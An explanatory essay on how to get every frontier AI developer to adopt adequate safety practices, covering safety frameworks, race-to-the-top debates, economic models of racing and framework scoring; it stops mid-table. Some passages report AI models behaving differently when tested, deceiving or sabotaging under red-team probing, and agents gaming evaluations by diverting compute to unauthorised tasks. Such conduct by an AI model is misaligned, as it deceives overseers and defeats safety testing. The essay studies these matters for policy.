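# Getting every frontier AI developer to adopt adequate safety practices

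## Why pressure to be safer is not the same as a minimum for everyone

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies train models not far behind. There is no official boundary, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The proposal covers companies that train models from scratch and those that substantially extend another developer's model. This boundary moves every month, so a model can stop counting as frontier while keeping all its abilities.

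One general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack, a disinformation campaign and the development of a weapon, so its developer's safety practices affect many risks at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on the same scale. These estimates are opinions, but they explain why people worry about the developer that does least on safety.

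Some developers test their models for dangerous abilities and publish detailed safety policies, while others with comparable models do much less. The adoption problem is getting all relevant developers, not only the leading few, to follow safe enough practices.

### Safety practices and safety frameworks

A safety practice is anything a developer routinely does to find or reduce the harm its models could cause. Most of the debate is about four such practices.

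Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do severe damage, or do it unaided. Testers set the model questions and tasks in areas such as biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and AI research. They try to draw out its full ability, because a weak attempt can make the model look safer than it is. Many developers add red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and adapt their methods as they go. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that it has none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that models increasingly recognise when they are being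 tested and may behave differently as a result.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse it. None of these safeguards is fully reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial systems. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

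Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing, so a single theft can undo most of the other safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights gives up much of this control by choice. Good security is expensive, and the highest level may be out of a company's reach. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that standard "currently not possible" and thought it would probably take help from national security agencies.

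The fourth practice is review by people who do not work for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for reviewers to assess a company against relevant standards and verify its safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. Current practice often falls short of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) describes outside evaluators who get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. An evaluator who can only type questions into a model is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than one who can also examine its internals.

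Companies set out these practices in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for severe risks and which safeguards they apply at each level of capability. A framework usually centres on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the company must tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Companies attach different consequences to their levels. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at a level it calls High, and also during development for models at the next level, Critical. Meta's framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, rules out release at High and stops development at Critical.

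Some of the frameworks that companies have published are also incomplete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, eight say when the company would halt development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks because, as Bengio and colleagues note, there are no standardised outside audits and little of the relevant information is public.

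### The race to the top and Adler's reply

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and hoped that others would copy it. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, but also argued that serious safety research needs access to the largest models, which means building them. The race to the top is the idea that a company will push its competitors to become safer by showing that safety can sell, and it is supposed to make this awkward position tenable. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that regulation, talented people's choice of where to work and sometimes customers pull other companies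 along.

There is evidence that pressure to be safer influences developers. Within a few months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built filters against bioweapons requests that resemble Anthropic's. Anthropic also says these voluntary policies informed early rules in California, New York and the European Union. This is the company's own account of its influence, and it cannot show what competitors would have done without that influence.

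Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded to this idea in "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 30 April 2025. He grants that competition improves some things. When customers complain that a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, which puts pressure on other companies to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with such problems at the time. But he writes that "creating pressure to be safer" is different from "making sure nobody acts unsafely", which he calls the adoption problem. Pressure can make some developers safer while others still act unsafely. His example is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

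The Meta example is weaker than the distinction it illustrates, because Meta did adopt a policy after 17 months, and a defender of the race to the top could count that as a success. But the delay does show that competition sets no deadline. A new generation of models can appear in much less than 17 months, and nothing obliged Meta to have a policy during that time.

Adler notes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic never claimed the race to the top would be enough. He objects that the slogan lacks a complement, and proposes "lifting up the floor", which means setting a minimum standard of safety practice for every covered developer. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one hope behind the frameworks was already that regulators would take voluntary company policies as a "floor" if the political will for regulation proved strong. By February 2026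 Anthropic had concluded that government action was moving slowly and that a single company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place. It split its policy into measures it would take whatever others did and measures it recommended to the whole industry. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles suggest. They agree that leading developers can get others to improve, and the open question is how many of the developers behind them will do so.

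A race to the top raises the safety practices of the best developer and, through imitation, the average, while a minimum standard raises the lowest. Suppose five developers score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 20 on some measure of safety practice. If the top four each gain ten points, the best score rises to 90 and the average from 62 to 70, but the lowest is still 20. Whether that is good progress depends on whether the best, average or lowest score determines the harm.

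### When the sum, the weakest or the best effort decides

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. Safety from an AI catastrophe fits this definition, and it has the usual problem with public goods: a developer that slows down to be careful bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. The standard economic analysis assumes that the total supply of a public good is the sum of the group members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. The smallest contribution sets the total in the weakest-link case, and the largest sets it in the best-shot case.

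Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the three cases with a city wall. In the first, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the second, attackers can climb over at the lowest point, so only that point matters. In the third, the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

AI risks fall under all three. Harm from everyday errors, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, is close to a sum. Each developer adds harm in proportion to its error rate and number of users, so a market leader that halves its error rate does a great deal of good whatever the others do. Help with biological weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem. A person looking for such help needs only one capable model that will provide it, so it matters little if all the others refuse. The risk that a model deceives its overseers undetected has a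 best-shot element, because if one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception, every developer can use it. The weakest effort still matters, though, because each of the others has to adopt the method.

Hirshleifer's main result is that groups undersupply a weakest-link good less severely than a good whose total is the ordinary sum of contributions. Nobody can leave the work to others, because anyone who does less lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. If AI safety were a weakest-link good, one might expect developers to behave rather well without rules.

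In Varian's version of the model, the adoption problem arises because developers' costs differ. Developer *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and *P* is the probability that the system holds, which rises with effort but by less and less. Suppose every developer values safety equally, at 1. In the weakest-link case, the best effort for the group is the level at which the gain from a little more effort, *P*′(*x*), equals the *average* of the costs. Left to themselves, the developers settle at best where *P*′(*x*) equals the *highest* cost. Because *P*′ falls as effort rises, this is a lower level of effort, and the developer with the highest cost sets it for everyone. A developer that exceeds this level bears extra cost without making the system more reliable. If all the developers had the same cost, the average and the highest would be equal and the problem would vanish.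 Varian also shows that when costs differ, adding members tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

The model has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody makes any effort because nobody else does. A legal standard of due care, under which a party is liable for a failure only if its own effort fell short, can steer everyone to the best of these outcomes. But the model includes only the developers' own losses. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm do not own an AI company, so even a group of identical developers would probably do too little.

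### A worked example with five developers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, five developers each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Four are careful, at 1% each, and one is careless, at 10%. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 86.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 13.5%.

Now suppose a race to the top leads the four careful developers to cut their risk tenfold, to 0.1% each. The total falls only to 10.4%, and it could not fall below 10% even if the four became perfectly safe. If the four instead stay at 1% and the careless developer cuts its risk to match theirs, the total falls to 4.9%. Over ten years at constant risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 77% with no change, about two-thirds if the four improve, and about 40% if only the careless developer does.

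Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could cause catastrophes at several of them in the same year. One catastrophe could also prevent others, for instance if governments responded by shutting down the whole industry. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year when the developers' risks overlap as much as possible and when no two catastrophes can happen in the same year, with each developer's own risk unchanged.

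| | Independent | Overlapping as much as possible | Never in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.5% | 10% | 14% |
| Four careful developers go from 1% to 0.1% | 10.4% | 10% | 10.4% |
| Careless developer goes from 10% to 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |

The two remedies rank in the same order in every column. Where the risks overlap fully, the work of the other four developers does not lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they fail only in years when the careless developer fails too. Overlap lowers that chance, but several catastrophes may then happen in the same year.

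The size of the gap between developers matters more than whether their risks are independent. With independent risks, the tenfold improvement by the four helps more than a minimum standard if the fifth developer's risk starts below about 4.5%. A minimum standard helps most when one developer is far worse than the rest, and much less when all are roughly equal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that more actors mean higher odds of a catastrophic error. In this example, adding a sixth developer as careless as the fifth would raise the combined starting risk from 13.5% to about 22%.

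These sums assume that the careless fifth developer stays at 10% while the others improve. A believer in the race to the top would object that it might copy the leaders' filters, or lose customers until it does. Strong defences elsewhere might also limit the damage it can cause. But the benefit of copying depends on how much the fifth developer improves. If the four reach 0.1% and the fifth follows them from 10% down to 5%, the total is 5.4%, nearly as good as bringing the fifth to 1% directly. If the fifth falls only to 9%, the total is still 9.4%.

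## Why competition leaves some developers behind

Whether a careless developer copies a safety practice from the leaders depends largely on who benefits from it. A company that buys an AI coding tool wants the tool to work, leave other files alone and not embarrass the company in front of customers. It pays for this kind of safety and can switch suppliers if it does not get it. The same company gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon. The filter protects third parties, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this benefit an externality because the price does not reflect it.

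The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Companies have least reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Harm from a model's help with a weapon can be all three, since the attack may come long after the conversation and investigators may never find out which model the attacker used. By contrast, a developer that delays a release for more testing may immediately lose customers to one that does not.

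### What buyers reward

Competition should therefore spread fixes for unreliable answers, protection against attackers who hijack a customer's AI agent, and safeguards against embarrassing output. The problems Adler concedes competition can fix are of this kind. Competition should do much less to spread dangerous-capability tests and misuse filters. These cost money and slow releases, and the filters sometimes block legitimate requests, so a developer can win customers by refusing less. Security of model weights falls in between. Every company wants to stop competitors from stealing its most valuable asset, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so a company will probably buy less protection than the public would want.

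Buyers do not always pay for safety, even their own. When Ford offered seatbelts as a $27 option in 1956, only 2% of its buyers took them.

The best argument for competition concerns alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developer and users intend. A model that deceives its user or fakes a test result is less useful as well as dangerous, so buyers have reason to prefer aligned models for their own benefit. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, in which an AI agent holds realistic conversations with a model to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and another model scores the results. Developers can now work to improve an alignment score much as they would a coding score. Misalignment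 scores fell sharply during 2025, with large improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable.

This is good evidence that commercial pressure can favor alignment. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, because the same companies also employ many people who would work on alignment anyway. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". xAI competes in the same market that rewarded the other three companies for improving, but that was not enough to make it keep up.

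Buyers will also punish misalignment only up to a point. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents split computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. When agents divert capacity, firms need less labour, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. The agents' goals include profit, so this gives them a reason to return to useful work. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and each firm treats that chance as beyond its control. As the chance rises, useful work becomes less rewarding but the unauthorised task does not, so agents divert more. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and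 their central answers produced only the low level, though this is closer to a survey of opinion than a measurement.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

Wanting to be first gives developers another reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's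 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* is the range of capability. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise the chance of disaster. A wider range of capability lowers it, because cutting safety then rarely changes who wins.

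The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for three states of knowledge.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

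Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. More teams make disaster more likely here, but they make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

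When teams know only their own capability, each team's safety level is proportional to that capability, up to complete safety. A team that knows it is weak can stay in the race only by taking risks, so a company that is behind on capability may fall behind on safety as a result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this from human participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but a greater risk of a setback if the participant won or tied. Falling behind drove participants towards the unsafe option. However, the setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out harm to others.

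Whether knowledge is dangerous depends on what the teams learn. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is in a model where teams choose their level of safety once and learn only about capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time and decide when to stop scaling. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from scaling, neither goes past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that no player wants to change alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. A developer might therefore do harm by revealing how close it is to the leader, but might help by making a pause easy to verify.

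One big limitation of the model for the adoption problem is its assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster and the other teams drop out. That might describe a race to build the first AI that can take control of events, but it does not describe a market in which several companies sell comparable AI systems and a terrorist could get help from any of them.

### A contest that pulls everyone to the most reckless level

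*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every developer ends up with a product. Each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, measured by *x*. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and a player's chance of winning the market is its own *x*^*α* divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^*α*. The higher *α* is, the more a small advantage in *x* raises a player's chance of winning. If any player's *x* exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest *x*. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains *π* from winning, where *π* can differ between players.

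A player whose restrictions are tighter than another's can loosen them a little and raise its chance of winning without changing the chance of catastrophe, because another player is still looser. It therefore gains by loosening until it matches the loosest player. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where players do not choose at random, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others do.

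The player that values winning most sets the common level. A level is stable only if nobody wants to go beyond it, and this player is the first to be tempted. If a careful company becomes more careful still, nothing changes. With *π* now standing for the most reckless player's prize, a stable level short of complete recklessness has to satisfy

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *απ*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*(*x*),

where *ε*(*x*) is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when *x* rises by 1%. The left side is the temptation to go further, and the right side is the danger of doing so. Suppose that two players compete, that risk rises in proportion to *x*, and that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. The best stable outcome carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe at *α* = 3 and a 42% chance at *α* = 30. Complete recklessness is always stable as well, since nobody gains by holding back alone.

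Two rivals are the worst case in this contest, provided that a catastrophe would do more harm than winning would do good. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. At *α* = 3, the 6.7% falls to about 5% with five players. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where firms divide a fixed pool of industry resources between speed and safety. In that model, a larger share of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. The two results share an author, and their disagreement suggests that the number of developers alone is a poor basis for policy.

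Polborn notes that developers do not converge on the same level of caution if loosening restrictions costs money and some of them value winning much less than others. Those who value it less may choose to be more careful than the most eager developer. Convergence also requires that the least careful developer alone determines the danger, which is roughly true of weakest-link risks such as help with biological weapons. If each developer instead has its own separate chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one reduces the total risk by staying careful, which gives it a reason not to match the most reckless.

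### Sellers that differ to avoid a price war

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) instead predicts that competing firms will choose different levels of quality. In its model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. All buyers prefer higher quality, but richer buyers will pay more for it. If two firms offer the same quality, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. So one firm chooses the highest possible quality, the other chooses a lower one, and both make a profit.

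A low-quality seller can earn less by improving, even if the improvement is free. When two sellers' qualities are fairly close, each seller's revenue is proportional to the gap between the two qualities divided by its own quality. If the low-quality seller rises from 75% to 90% of the leader's quality, its revenue falls by two-thirds and the leader's by 60%. Shaked and Sutton also prove that both firms earn more when the leader improves. This works against a race to the top, because the leader's improvement relieves the pressure on the firm behind it.

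A minimum standard can narrow the quality gap between competitors. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) studies firms that pay more up front for higher quality and then compete on price. A standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller already meets the standard but improves too, to escape the sharper price competition. Because the standard limits how far apart the two can stay, prices fall relative to quality and every consumer is better off. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when high quality also benefits people other than the buyer, and gives safety products as the example.

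These results depend on the kind of market. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild standard always lowers total welfare when firms compete on quantity instead of price. Pezzino finds that with three such firms, a standard raises average quality but still lowers welfare if all the firms are domestic, though the entry of foreign firms might reverse this. Shaked and Sutton's conclusion also changes when more than two firms are in the market. At least two then choose the top quality, and no firm makes a profit. That result assumes a fairly narrow range of incomes among buyers, which leaves room for only two profitable products. AI has a much wider range of buyers, from individuals to armies, so there is probably more room for different levels of safety.

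A more basic difficulty is that quality in these economic models is something buyers want. The theory can explain why one developer sells a cheaper and less reliable AI model, but it gives no seller a commercial reason to protect third parties. It may even favour the less safe seller. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) shows that as a product's basic benefit grows relative to what people will pay for quality, the low-quality seller comes to dominate first in market share and then in profit. Kuhn's result probably applies to safeguards that protect strangers, because AI models are very useful and most buyers will pay little for such safeguards.

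### What would tell convergence from dispersion

Polborn's contest predicts that developers with comparable models will end up equally cautious, while Shaked and Sutton's market predicts that they will continue to differ. The wide spread in companies' safety scores fits the second prediction, but it would also appear if developers were still converging, or if some had much more to gain from winning than others.

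Following the same practices at the same companies over several generations of models is more informative. If Polborn is right, careful developers will drop safeguards until they match the least careful competitor with a comparable model. If Shaked and Sutton are right, the gap in safety will last, and the less safe model will be cheaper or will sell to customers who care less about safety. Both could be right about different practices, so the comparison should cover each practice separately. Buyers pay for reliability but not for bioweapons filters, so developers could continue to differ on reliability while their filters all weaken to the level of the least careful competitor.

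The best test of whether Ronnen's or Polborn's model fits AI developers would be how the leaders respond after a law forces a lagging developer to improve. In Ronnen's model, the leaders raise their own standards to stay ahead. In Polborn's contest, the most reckless player's preferences determine the level everyone chooses, unless the law sets a stricter minimum, in which case everyone does exactly what the law requires.

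### Whether caution hands the lead to reckless developers

Some people who work on AI risk think uneven adoption of safety practices could be worse than slow progress for everyone. They argue that more capable developers improve faster, because they attract more investment and their models help with research. Careful developers move more slowly, since tests take time and a failed test can mean retraining. Without enforcement, only careful developers adopt new safeguards, so each safeguard slows them further, until a reckless developer takes the lead and pulls away. On this view, the leader is most reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak.

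Suppose two teams compete under Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule with *μ* = 1, neither knows its capability, and one always keeps its safety at 0.5. If the other team also chooses 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. As the other team becomes more careful, the chance falls to 42.6% at a safety level of about 0.83, then rises to 43.8% at complete safety because the careful team loses too often. Extra caution can therefore increase the risk, but in this example the increase is small, and complete safety is still better than matching the less careful team.

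The result changes a lot if the rival responds. Suppose that enmity is 1 and one team credibly commits to complete safety. The other team no longer needs to cut corners to win, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster is then 12%, compared with 50% when both teams race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect in their model. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace.

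In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers that divide computing power between research, safety and customers. When all three race, each spends half its computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a forecasting scenario, not from data. If one developer cuts its research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would bring it down to 6%. Slowing down alone therefore helps, but it achieves only 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

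Most of that reduction comes from the careful developer creating less danger itself. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61%, because Gan adds up the hazards from each developer. If only the fastest developer's hazard counted, one company's restraint would help only by slowing its rivals, and they do not always slow down. With three developers at nearly equal speeds, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for leadership is more than three times what each developer is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's model also leaves out two of the things that worry people most, which are that some developers may put less effort into safety than others and that a lead in capability may attract more investment.

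*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm, while subsidizing a much more safety-conscious one often helps. Strengthening the more careful company therefore does not necessarily make everyone safer.

A rival catching up is not always a bad sign. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the cautious equilibrium, the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research, and the follower races until it draws level. Both then wait for safety research to catch up, unless they are already too far ahead of it. This equilibrium exists only if the danger is high enough. If the danger is low, both firms race. The equilibrium is also harder to sustain when firms can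 hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The record so far does not fit the argument's conclusion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to publish safety frameworks, and their models are still among the most capable. This does not show that caution has no competitive disadvantage, since rich companies can afford both large models and large safety teams. Anthropic has also lost business because of its caution. After it sought assurances that the US military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The disadvantage would be more worrying if a developer with weak safeguards took a clear lead in capability and kept it for several generations while its careful competitors delayed releases to run tests that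 it skipped.

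## Measuring which developers follow adequate practices

Finding out whether careful developers are getting the others to improve requires listing the developers that matter, setting the criteria before looking at anyone's record, scoring each company's written commitments, and checking what each company does. Most published measurements cover only some of these steps, so the same company can score 83% in one and 33% in another.

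The choice of developers to list affects measured coverage, which is the share of relevant developers, or of relevant models, that a standard binds in practice. Leaving out the companies that do worst raises the figure without improving any company's practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute chose them using a public ranking of models from April 2026, their continued investment in frontier systems, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, and it left out Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, tracks 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. A fair list includes every developer close enough to the frontier, whether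 or not it publishes anything, and needs revising with each generation of models.

### Who has published a safety framework

The easiest check is whether a company has a safety framework at all. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Magic, a small coding company, and Naver, a Korean internet company, published theirs in mid-2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA followed in early 2025. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version that August.

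So many frameworks appeared in early 2025 because sixteen companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR counts twelve companies that have published a framework, or 60% of the twenty signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are on neither list.

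The Seoul pledge seems to have worked better than Anthropic's example alone. Four companies published a framework in the 16 months after Anthropic's announcement, and seven more did so around the pledge's deadline. But companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and the pledge didn't cover companies that never signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai still had no full published framework. A company could have a private one, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give theirs to regulators, but outsiders could not score it.

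### Scoring what the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
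- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, where 0% means the framework does not mention the practice. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

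Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. To see what is possible now, Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of its peers. That ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

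The peer ceiling combines promises from different companies, and no single company makes all of them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gets 90% for having a management committee for AI risk. OpenAI also gets 90% for a board committee that oversees safety, because the board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic gets 75% for having an executive responsible for its safety policy, and Microsoft gets 50% for mentioning independent internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero.

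The table splits the median company's shortfall into the part it could close by copying its peers and the part no company has closed yet.

| | Median | Peer ceiling | Could close by copying | Beyond every peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
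| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 points | 46 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance may be an adoption problem. They use the term more narrowly than Adler does, to mean that a mature practice exists but most companies do not use it. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies can copy. The low scores for risk analysis may instead reflect an innovation problem, meaning that no mature practice exists to adopt. A law can make a company appoint a risk officer, but companies could not comply with a law requiring a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how to produce one. Research would help more than legislation with risk analysis.

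The peer ceiling does not always distinguish between these two problems. Nine of the twelve companies score zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three score at most 10%. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated workstream for this, but the practice has since disappeared from the frameworks, so the low scores could be mistaken for an innovation problem. Every company also scores below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept in terms that outsiders can verify. This may be partly because the estimates are hard, and partly because companies do not want to be held to a number.

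The ceiling may also be too high for some criteria. On 16 of the 65, the company with the best score is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous level can promise a lot because it will probably not have to act on those promises.

Several other caveats apply to the study. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, so a company that sets its danger threshold far too high can still score well. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the February 2026 changes. The median excludes companies that published no framework. If the eight Seoul signatories without one were counted as zero, the median for all twenty would be 10.5%.

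### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute assesses more than companies' frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and preparation for AI that could escape human control. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's score is the average of its six area grades, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

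| | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Index score, Summer 2026 | Grade | Grade in Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
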